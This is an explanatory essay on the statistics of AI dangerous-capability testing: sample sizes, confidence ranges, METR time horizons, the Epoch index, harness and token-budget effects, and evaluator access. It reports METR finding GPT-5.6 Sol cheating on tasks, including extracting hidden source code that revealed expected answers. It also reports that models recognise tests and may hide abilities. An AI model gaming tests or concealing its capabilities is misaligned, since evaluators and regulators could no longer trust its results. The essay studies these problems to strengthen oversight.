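|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The assessor has to choose the row before testing starts. If an assessor planned for 299 attempts, saw one success and then extended the test to 473, the risk of a false clearance would rise above 5%, because the system would have a second chance to pass.

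### Three runs out of ten

Real tests of dangerous abilities are often much smaller than this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, saw one model finish a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs and a later version finish it in 6 of 10. The success rate seems to have doubled. But the exact 95% range is about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second, so the two overlap widely. (These ranges are arithmetic on AISI's counts, not AISI's own figures.)

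If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell among the 20 runs by chance, the later version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. It is probably better, but 20 runs are too few to establish that.

For a margin of error of e, an assessor needs roughly this many independent attempts:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Estimating a 30% success rate with a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percentage points takes about 323 attempts, and reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 8,100. Halving the margin always takes four times as many attempts.

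Three complete attacks in ten runs still prove that the first version can sometimes carry out this attack. Ten failures would have proved much less, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

### Which end of the range counts

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any system that finishes this attack more than 20% of the time. The first version's true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so it needs the safeguards if officials go by the top of the range but not if they go by the bottom. The later version needs them under either rule, because even the bottom of its range is above 20%.

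With only ten runs, no system could pass the stricter rule, because even one that fails all ten has an upper bound of 26% on its success rate. With 100 runs and a 5% chance of error allowed at the line, the stricter rule clears a system that succeeds at most 13 times, and the more lenient rule clears one that succeeds at most 27 times.

| True success rate | Chance of clearance if the top of the range must be below 20% | Chance of clearance unless the bottom of the range is above 20% |
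|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 15% | 35% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 5% | 97% |
| 25% | Under 1% | 72% |
| 30% | Under 1% | 30% |

The stricter rule puts unnecessary safeguards on most systems with a true rate of 15%, while the lenient rule clears most systems with a true rate of 25%, which need safeguards. More runs would reduce both errors, but for any given number of runs the regulator has to choose which error to risk.

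Whether officials judge a model by the top or the bottom of its capability range should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard rule from decision theory. If releasing a dangerous model would be L times as harmful as delaying a safe one, officials should release a model only when the odds that it is dangerous are 1 to L or lower. If L is 100, they need to be about 99% sure that the model is safe. It is therefore sensible to use the top of the range when testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon. Officials might reasonably use the bottom for an ability that could cause only minor, reversible harm.

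*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to trials like Anthropic's weapons-planning study. It says such a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. It also argues against treating a statistically insignificant result as reassuring, since a trial with few participants will rarely find a significant effect even if there is one. To claim safety, researchers should show that the effect lies within limits they set in advance.

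### Testing ten abilities, or stopping early

Testing a model for several dangerous abilities raises the chance of a false clearance, as does submitting several versions of it. If a model were exactly at the limit on ten abilities and each test had a 5% error rate, the chance of wrongly clearing it on at least one would be 40%.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use standard corrections for testing several abilities at once. Their basic test assumes that the success rate is at or above the limit, and declares the ability absent only if the results would be very unlikely on that assumption. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests. With ten abilities, each test gets an error rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, so ruling out a 1% success rate takes 528 failures per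 ability instead of 299. They also derive a Simes correction, which considers all the results together and is less strict.

The correction makes sense if each pass lets the developer drop the safeguards against that one ability, because the chances of a wrong pass add up across the ten tests. If a model has to pass all ten tests before anything changes, 299 attempts per ability are enough without the correction. A model that is over the limit on any ability has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all ten.

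Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections in studies that look for evidence of danger, where they warn that the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks. A stricter standard of proof makes it harder to declare a model dangerous in those studies, but harder to declare it safe in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's, so the two sets of advice do not conflict. A law that required only "a correction for multiple tests" could therefore protect the public or the developer, depending on which claim the assessor had to prove.

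Assessors can avoid some of the extra attempts by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates the evidence after every attempt. Suppose an assessor wants to distinguish a system with a success rate at Model Q's 8% limit from one at 4%, with a 5% chance of either error. The assessor starts with even odds between the two rates. Each failed attempt multiplies the odds in favour of 4% by 0.96/0.92, or about 1.04, and each success halves them. The assessor clears the system if the odds reach 19 to 1 and flags it if they fall to 1 to 19.

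A system that never succeeded would pass after 70 attempts, and each success would add about 16 to that number. Five successes at the very start would end the test. The assessor may look at the results after every attempt because the stopping points already allow for it, unlike an ordinary confidence interval. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that when a capability is absent, their sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees. This saving is less helpful for planning a budget, because if a system's true rate is between 4% and 8%, the odds can stay near even for a long time and prolong the test.

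They also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones that had reported no dangerous capability were too small to support that conclusion at the limits implied by the evaluations' policy claims.

### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

All these numbers depend on the attempts being independent. Repeated runs of the same task aren't, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

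Suppose an assessor runs 50 such tasks six times each, for 300 attempts, and the model solves the mixed tasks half the time. Its overall success rate is 50%. Statisticians measure how similar the results within a task are by their correlation, ρ, which is 0.67 here. They then divide the number of attempts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 6 runs per task, the design effect is about 4.3, so the 300 attempts give only as much information as about 69 independent ones. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, but someone who treated the attempts as independent would report 6. The assessor needs more tasks to reduce the margin much further, because even 50,000 attempts, a thousand per task, would give only as much information as about 75 independent ones.

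Benchmarks can have the same weakness even when evaluators run each question only once, because benchmark writers often produce many questions from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 questions per template and a correlation of just 0.1 between results from the same template, a benchmark provides only as much information as one with less than a third as many independent questions.

Reports don't always include enough data to make this correction. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the model gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 test prompts. Testers had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total. As Kaur points out, the share of prompts that ever produced a harmful answer was between 0.33% and 3.09%, but nobody can work out the share of answers that were harmful. A user who sends one request and gets one answer would care more about the second figure.

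The right margin of error also depends on what the assessor wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions like them. In the 50-task example, the margin for benchmark accuracy is only about 3 points, because the only uncertainty is how the model would do if it tried the same tasks again. The margin for generalized accuracy is the 12 points above, because a different 50 tasks might have been harder.

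A regulator nearly always wants the second measure, since an attacker won't choose a network from the test. AISI's ten runs all used the same simulated attack, so even a thousand such runs wouldn't show how the model does against other networks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A company could therefore truthfully report that its new model beat its old one on a benchmark, even if the evidence didn't show that the new model was better at that kind of task in general.

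Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and compared ways of calculating the ranges. They favour mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This approach gave similar scores with narrower ranges, but it depends on more assumptions about the data. The AI Security Institute has developed a related method, HiBayES, and reports that it works well on tasks that a model always or never solves.

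Mixed models also help an assessor decide how to allocate a limited number of attempts. AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table questions varied less when the same question was repeated but more from one question to another. An assessor who wanted a narrower range for the tables would therefore gain more from writing new questions, while repeating existing questions would help relatively more with logic.

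Generalized accuracy extends only to similar questions, though, and the questions in a safety benchmark may not resemble real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular benchmarks with about 9,000 requests people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real requests. They may still resemble attackers' requests, which may also look unlike ordinary ones, but Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a more theoretical paper by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, examines when testing part of a family of tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family. When the tasks come from several environments, the number of tests needed depends on how much those environments differ.

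### Rates too low for any benchmark

Some harms are so serious that even a tiny success rate matters, and Kaur calculates where benchmarks stop being useful for them. Suppose officials want to know whether a model's rate of harmful answers is p or only half of p. If the model gives no harmful answers in n independent trials, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

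AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, works well for distinguishing a model that complies with 1% of such requests from one that complies with 0.5%. If the model refuses all 520, the odds of the higher rate fall to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, so officials learn very little.

Kaur then assumes that no one can run more than 100,000 independent trials. If p is below about 1 in 72,000, even a perfect result can't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that for anything rarer, people should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

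The boundary is much higher for tests of AI agents, which take longer. METR makes about 1,000 runs to measure one model, which usually takes at least one to two weeks. If those runs were independent, the boundary would be about 1 in 720. But METR runs each task six times, so the runs count as fewer than 1,000 independent trials and the boundary is even higher.

Changing how answers are scored can move an ability above the boundary. If a scorer counts borderline answers as harmful, harmful answers become more common, so a record with none is stronger evidence. The drawback, as with scoring the steps of a cyberattack separately, is that the assessor measures something other than the harm itself.

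Skilled testers can also learn far more from each trial. Suppose, as Kaur does for illustration, that a team of experts would succeed in getting dangerous help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by the whole team would then cut the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. Getting the same reduction from benchmark prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a rate of 0.1%. The team's hundreds of prompts would count as one trial because each prompt depends on the answers before it. To find the real percentages, an assessor could have the team try the same methods on a model already known to have the ability. That would partly answer the objection that nobody knows how often skilled testers would miss a danger. But Kaur warns that the estimate would be too optimistic if the new model recognised the test and hid its ability.

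Kaur audited eight existing test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 questions. Seven have the 299 questions needed to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out a 0.1% rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on the smaller StrongREJECT 73% of the time. The suites are worse at comparing models. If a new version halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the largest suite would have a 59% chance of detecting the improvement and the smallest a 15% chance.

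Kaur acknowledges that the audit has limits. It takes the number of questions from each suite but assumes the rates of harm. One of the eight suites, XSTest, includes 250 harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, so nobody should use its size to judge a claim about weapons. The mathematics is also decades old, but the calculation is easy to check and would let a regulator reject an inadequate test before anyone ran it. Instead of reporting "no harmful answers in 520 trials", a developer would have to say that the rate was below 0.57% on requests like those in the test.

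### METR's time horizon

Success rates depend on task difficulty, so they are hard to compare across tests. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by using human working time as the scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It isn't the time the model itself takes, which is usually much shorter.

METR's suite has 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, from a second to more than 20 hours long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how METR turns a model's results into a horizon. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

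chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's observed successes and failures most likely. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and a β of about 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's fit. The curve gives the model an 82% chance on a one-hour task, 66% on a four-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The model can therefore be expected to complete some tasks that are longer than its 12-hour horizon.

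Many of the tasks are variants of one another, and METR groups these into about 80 families. It gives tasks in large families less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR calculates a 95% interval using the bootstrap. To build each sample, it draws families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at each task in the same way. It refits the curve to each sample and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

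These ranges are wide. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. An older, smaller suite put the top of the range at 21 hours. METR narrowed the range by adding tasks, increasing the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Human experts have completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR uses estimates of how long the others take.

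In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The suite had only five tasks of 16 hours or more and none longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval comes from extending the curve past the data.

A wide range can still show whether a model is above a legal threshold. If extra safeguards were required above a horizon of eight hours, Mythos Preview would need them under either decision rule, because its whole range is above eight hours. Opus 4.5 would need them only under the rule that uses the top of the range. If the threshold were 24 hours, the result for Mythos Preview would also depend on the rule.

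The intervals account for error from the choice of tasks but not from other sources. METR's analysis shows how much some of those sources affect the estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
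| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |

The second row is odd because a model that did better on easy tasks would get a lower score. Failing a few very short tasks makes the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. A developer couldn't easily exploit this, but it would be hard to defend in a legal test.

The last row reflects uncertainty about how long tasks take people. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, which makes the best models' horizons look longer than they are. METR is very uncertain about the size of the adjustment and can't rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction. Most of the alternatives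 it tried gave recent models shorter 50% horizons but stayed within the published intervals.

Critics have focused on the intervals and on the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet is plainly better. But a test can separate two models with overlapping intervals if both have taken the same tasks. Suppose one model solves 40 of 100 tasks and another solves 49, so that their intervals overlap. If the second model solved ten tasks that the first missed, and the first solved only one that the second missed, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time between equally good models. METR (2026), an essay by one of the time horizon's creators, notes that comparisons between models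 are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates, but says there is still little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. At high success rates, a hard task lowers the average more than an easy one raises it, since no task can have a success rate above 100%. METR's own adjustment for errors in task length would instead lengthen the 80% horizons by perhaps 20%. A commenter on the post thought that estimates of the 80% horizon currently depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions. A regulator shouldn't base a legal limit on an estimate this uncertain.

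Horizons at higher reliability are even harder to measure. METR's essay estimates that a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, which is more than the whole current suite. Faulty tasks would also have to be much rarer than 1 in 100. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

According to the essay, the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon, because the horizons span several orders of magnitude and an error of a factor of two hardly changes the slope. That helps forecasters more than regulators, who need to know whether a particular model is above or below a threshold. The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task in the suite. In follow-up work, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight.

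### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which earlier comparisons of GPT-4.5 and o3 relied on, covers a wider range of skills. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI can't simply average the scores. It uses item response theory, which exam boards developed to compare students who took different exams. A model that scores 60% on a hard benchmark should rank above one that scores 60% on an easy benchmark, and Epoch AI can tell which benchmark is harder by comparing the scores of models tested on both.

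Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The programming benchmark WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

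Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports each model's capability with a 90% credible interval. This is a range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near zero or 100% is consistent with a wide range of capabilities.

The index's values have no natural units. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A legal threshold of 150 would therefore mean GPT-5's level on the index. The threshold's meaning could also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds data, which can slightly shift a model's value even if nobody has retested it. A legislature could avoid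 this by naming a fixed edition of the index, but the benchmarks in that edition would eventually saturate.

The index takes its single scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects to placing humans and AI models on one scale, since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, and tries four separate skills instead. Epoch AI cautions that a specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. Some scores come from developers, who can choose which results to publish or train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective publishing by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but neither practice makes the interval wider.

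The two scales roughly agree on the speed of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, which matches the 131 days METR measured for models released since 2023.

For a dangerous ability, a regulator would need a more specific measure than the general index, which contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore adds 34 of them to build a separate cyber index (*Domain-specific ECI*). A model could have a narrow range on the general index and still have no cyber score if too few people had tested it for hacking.

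## Whether a standard test shows what a model can do

More trials narrow the range around a model's success rate, but only for the set-up the assessor used. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose an assessor tests this model on 1,000 tasks with the smaller allowance and sees 50 successes. The 95% range is 3.7% to 6.5%, so the model passes under Model Q's 8% limit. With 100,000 tasks, the range would shrink to about 4.9% to 5.1%. The model would still pass, though an attacker who paid for 50 million tokens would succeed six times as often.

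A test's protocol includes the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may process and produce during a task, and the harness, which is the software that provides the model's tools, memory and prompts. An assessor who gives every model the same harness and budget can compare the models, but may miss what one could do with a better harness or a larger budget. Bringing out more of a model's ability is called elicitation, and an assessor does this by repeatedly adapting the set-up to each model. But the scores then depend partly on the assessor's skill and patience, and two models' scores no longer come from the same test.

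### One benchmark, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The second harness also kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories (compaction).

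| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both are measured at maximum effort. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the provider's harness than at maximum effort in the standard harness, and the run without reasoning cost less.

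OpenAI had already seen this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

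ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its own products use. Testing with those settings is more useful to a regulator worried about misuse, because OpenAI's customers can turn them on. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, although it can still disadvantage a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning.

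Many reports mixed results from the two harnesses, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage did the same. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Three time horizons for one model

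Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
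|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The standard method's interval doesn't include either of the other estimates, because it doesn't account for uncertainty about the scoring rule. If a law required extra safeguards above a horizon of eight hours, GPT-5.6 Sol's interval would include that limit under the standard method but lie entirely above it if METR left out the cheating.

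METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art.

The right way to count cheating depends on what the regulator wants to know. Copying a hidden answer doesn't show that a model can do weeks of software engineering, so counting it as a success overstates that ability. But counting it as a failure may understate the ability, since the model might have solved the task without the shortcut. If the regulator is worried about hacking, finding and exploiting a bug to cheat is some evidence of danger. METR believes the harness's prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often models cheat, so an assessor could change the measured horizon by rewriting them.

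### How success grows with the token budget

On cyber tasks, a smaller token budget made the leading models look both less capable and slower to improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that their 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

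A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. One of its simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A budget large enough for today's tasks will be too small when models can do longer ones, so a law that fixed the budget would go out of date much as a compute threshold does.

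Attackers don't need special skills to benefit from giving a model a larger token budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau observed.

AISI nevertheless limits models to 2.5 million tokens in some of its tests. AISI says that without the limit, models succeed so often on its narrow cyber tasks that it can't calculate their horizons. The limited tests understate what models can do, but they let AISI measure and compare the results.

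Larger budgets help less in some other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
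| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and reports a margin of 11 points. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because evaluators already use large token budgets for them. When AISI instead raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on these two benchmarks rose by about 25%.

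Generous test conditions can also make a model look better than it would be in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per run and counted the run as successful if any of them was right. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added about 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Someone asking a difficult medical question usually has nobody to tell them which of several answers is right. The feedback is more realistic for a break-in, because an attacker can see whether an attempt worked.

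### Testing as a lower bound

Tests set only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so their results can lag behind what the model can actually do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model the size of this lag in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, assuming that tests can miss dangerous abilities but never give false alarms.

They place all dangers on a single scale, on which a higher number is more severe. A system fails every test above its true level. Below that level, a test may or may not detect the danger, and the detection rate r describes how sensitive the tests are at each point on the scale. The assessor's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The chance that this estimate is no higher than some level y is:

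F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to the true level

If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than d is e^(−kd). The average shortfall, which Bova and colleagues call bias, soon settles at about 1/k. With k = 2, the estimate is half a unit too low on average, and with k = 0.5 it is two units too low.

Detection lags because few tests can reveal that a system has only just crossed a limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and systems become more dangerous by one unit a year. When a system reaches 5.1, only tests between 5 and 5.1 can show that it has crossed. A year later, tests between 5 and 6.1 can, so detection is more likely.

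In an example from Bova and colleagues, the scale ends at 10. The detection rates in the table reproduce their results.

| Detection rate | Average lag if the tests detect the crossing | Chance of missing it completely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | 0.5 years | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5 at every level | 1.5 years | 8% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | Just under 0.5 years | 9% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.3 years | 41% |

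The lag in the last row looks better than the lag in the second row only because it leaves out the 41% of cases in which nobody detects the crossing. So many are missed because the tests are weak just above the limit and almost useless further above it.

Better harnesses and larger budgets can make tests more sensitive, which reduces both the bias and the lag. Repeating an unchanged set of tests on the same system doesn't help, because under the model's assumptions the results would be the same. Adding tests only near the current estimate may leave the assessor further behind as systems improve, while adding them only near the limit prevents officials from seeing systems approach it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between the two and starting early, since a late start requires more spending in less time.

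They doubt that their assumptions hold in practice. Real tests do give false alarms, and a single scale can't represent a system that is good at hacking but poor at biology. They also found it hard to work out detection rates from published evaluations. A testing body can use their model to help decide where to add tests, but not to calculate how late it will detect a particular danger.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that this could make test results a poor guide to behaviour after release. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models distinguish tests from real use well above chance, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 showed signs of recognising a test in about 9% of its responses in one evaluation. The *Beam Model Technical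 Report* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Reporting a curve and declaring the effort

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report success rates at several token budgets instead of one. For example, Model Q's attestation might give a success rate of 6% with 2 million tokens, 11% with 10 million and 15% with 50 million. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, the model could probably do better with more tokens. A regulator could also apply the 8% limit at a budget a likely attacker could afford.

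AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each model by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks the model can solve has stopped rising. Assessors could reasonably stop testing at that budget. But the difficulty may also level off because the harness manages the model's memory badly, so a plateau doesn't prove that the assessor has found the most the model can do.

At a limit of 50 million tokens, runs in AISI's cyber tests cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, the 299 attempts needed to rule out a 1% success rate would cost about $3,000, and the 2,995 needed to rule out a 0.1% rate would cost about $30,000. The cost rises quickly beyond that because each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

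Irregular, which ran similar tests alongside AISI, proposes also reporting the cost per success. If each attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, an attacker would spend an average of $50 per successful attack. This figure usually falls as the token budget increases from a very low level, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Knowing the cost per success would help a regulator judge which attackers could afford to use the ability.

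A curve still depends on the harness, so the attestation must still state how much effort went into elicitation. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses and labels them clearly. A regulator could similarly require one result from a common protocol, for comparing models, and another from the assessor's best effort, for deciding on safeguards. The rule could set a minimum budget and amount of specialist time for the second result, but leave the methods to the assessor. This would cost more, and developers might complain that their assessor was more skilled than their rivals' assessors.

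### Fine-tuned test versions and deeper access

Fine-tuning a model on an assessor's own data, if the developer allows it, can reveal harmful abilities that ordinary prompts miss (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). This gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, though the estimate may overstate what customers could get from a closed model that they can't fine-tune. Fine-tuning also creates a more dangerous version of the model, which the developer and assessor then have to protect along with the training data.

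Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels, which are separate from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues.

| Access level | What assessors can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read its answers and reasoning; test versions that don't refuse requests | Outline of the training data; claims about internal test results; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
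| 2 | Also fine-tune it and see the probability of each word it produces | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Also examine and alter its internal activity | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

At the first level, assessors still face the limits that Srivastava proved for tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The word probabilities available at the second level mainly reduce sampling error, because assessors learn more from each answer. Fine-tuning does more to close the elicitation gap. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide second-level access now, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried third-level access on a closed model.

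Assessors often get much less time than the table suggests. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week they can run existing tests, but they usually can't build a new harness or repeat tests that went wrong. Longer evaluations can delay a release and take up the developer's staff time. The developer may also change the model in those weeks and release a different version from the one the assessors tested. Deeper access also risks leaks, because word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design.

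METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that access to a model doesn't guarantee independence from its developer. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

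### What "under standard conditions" means

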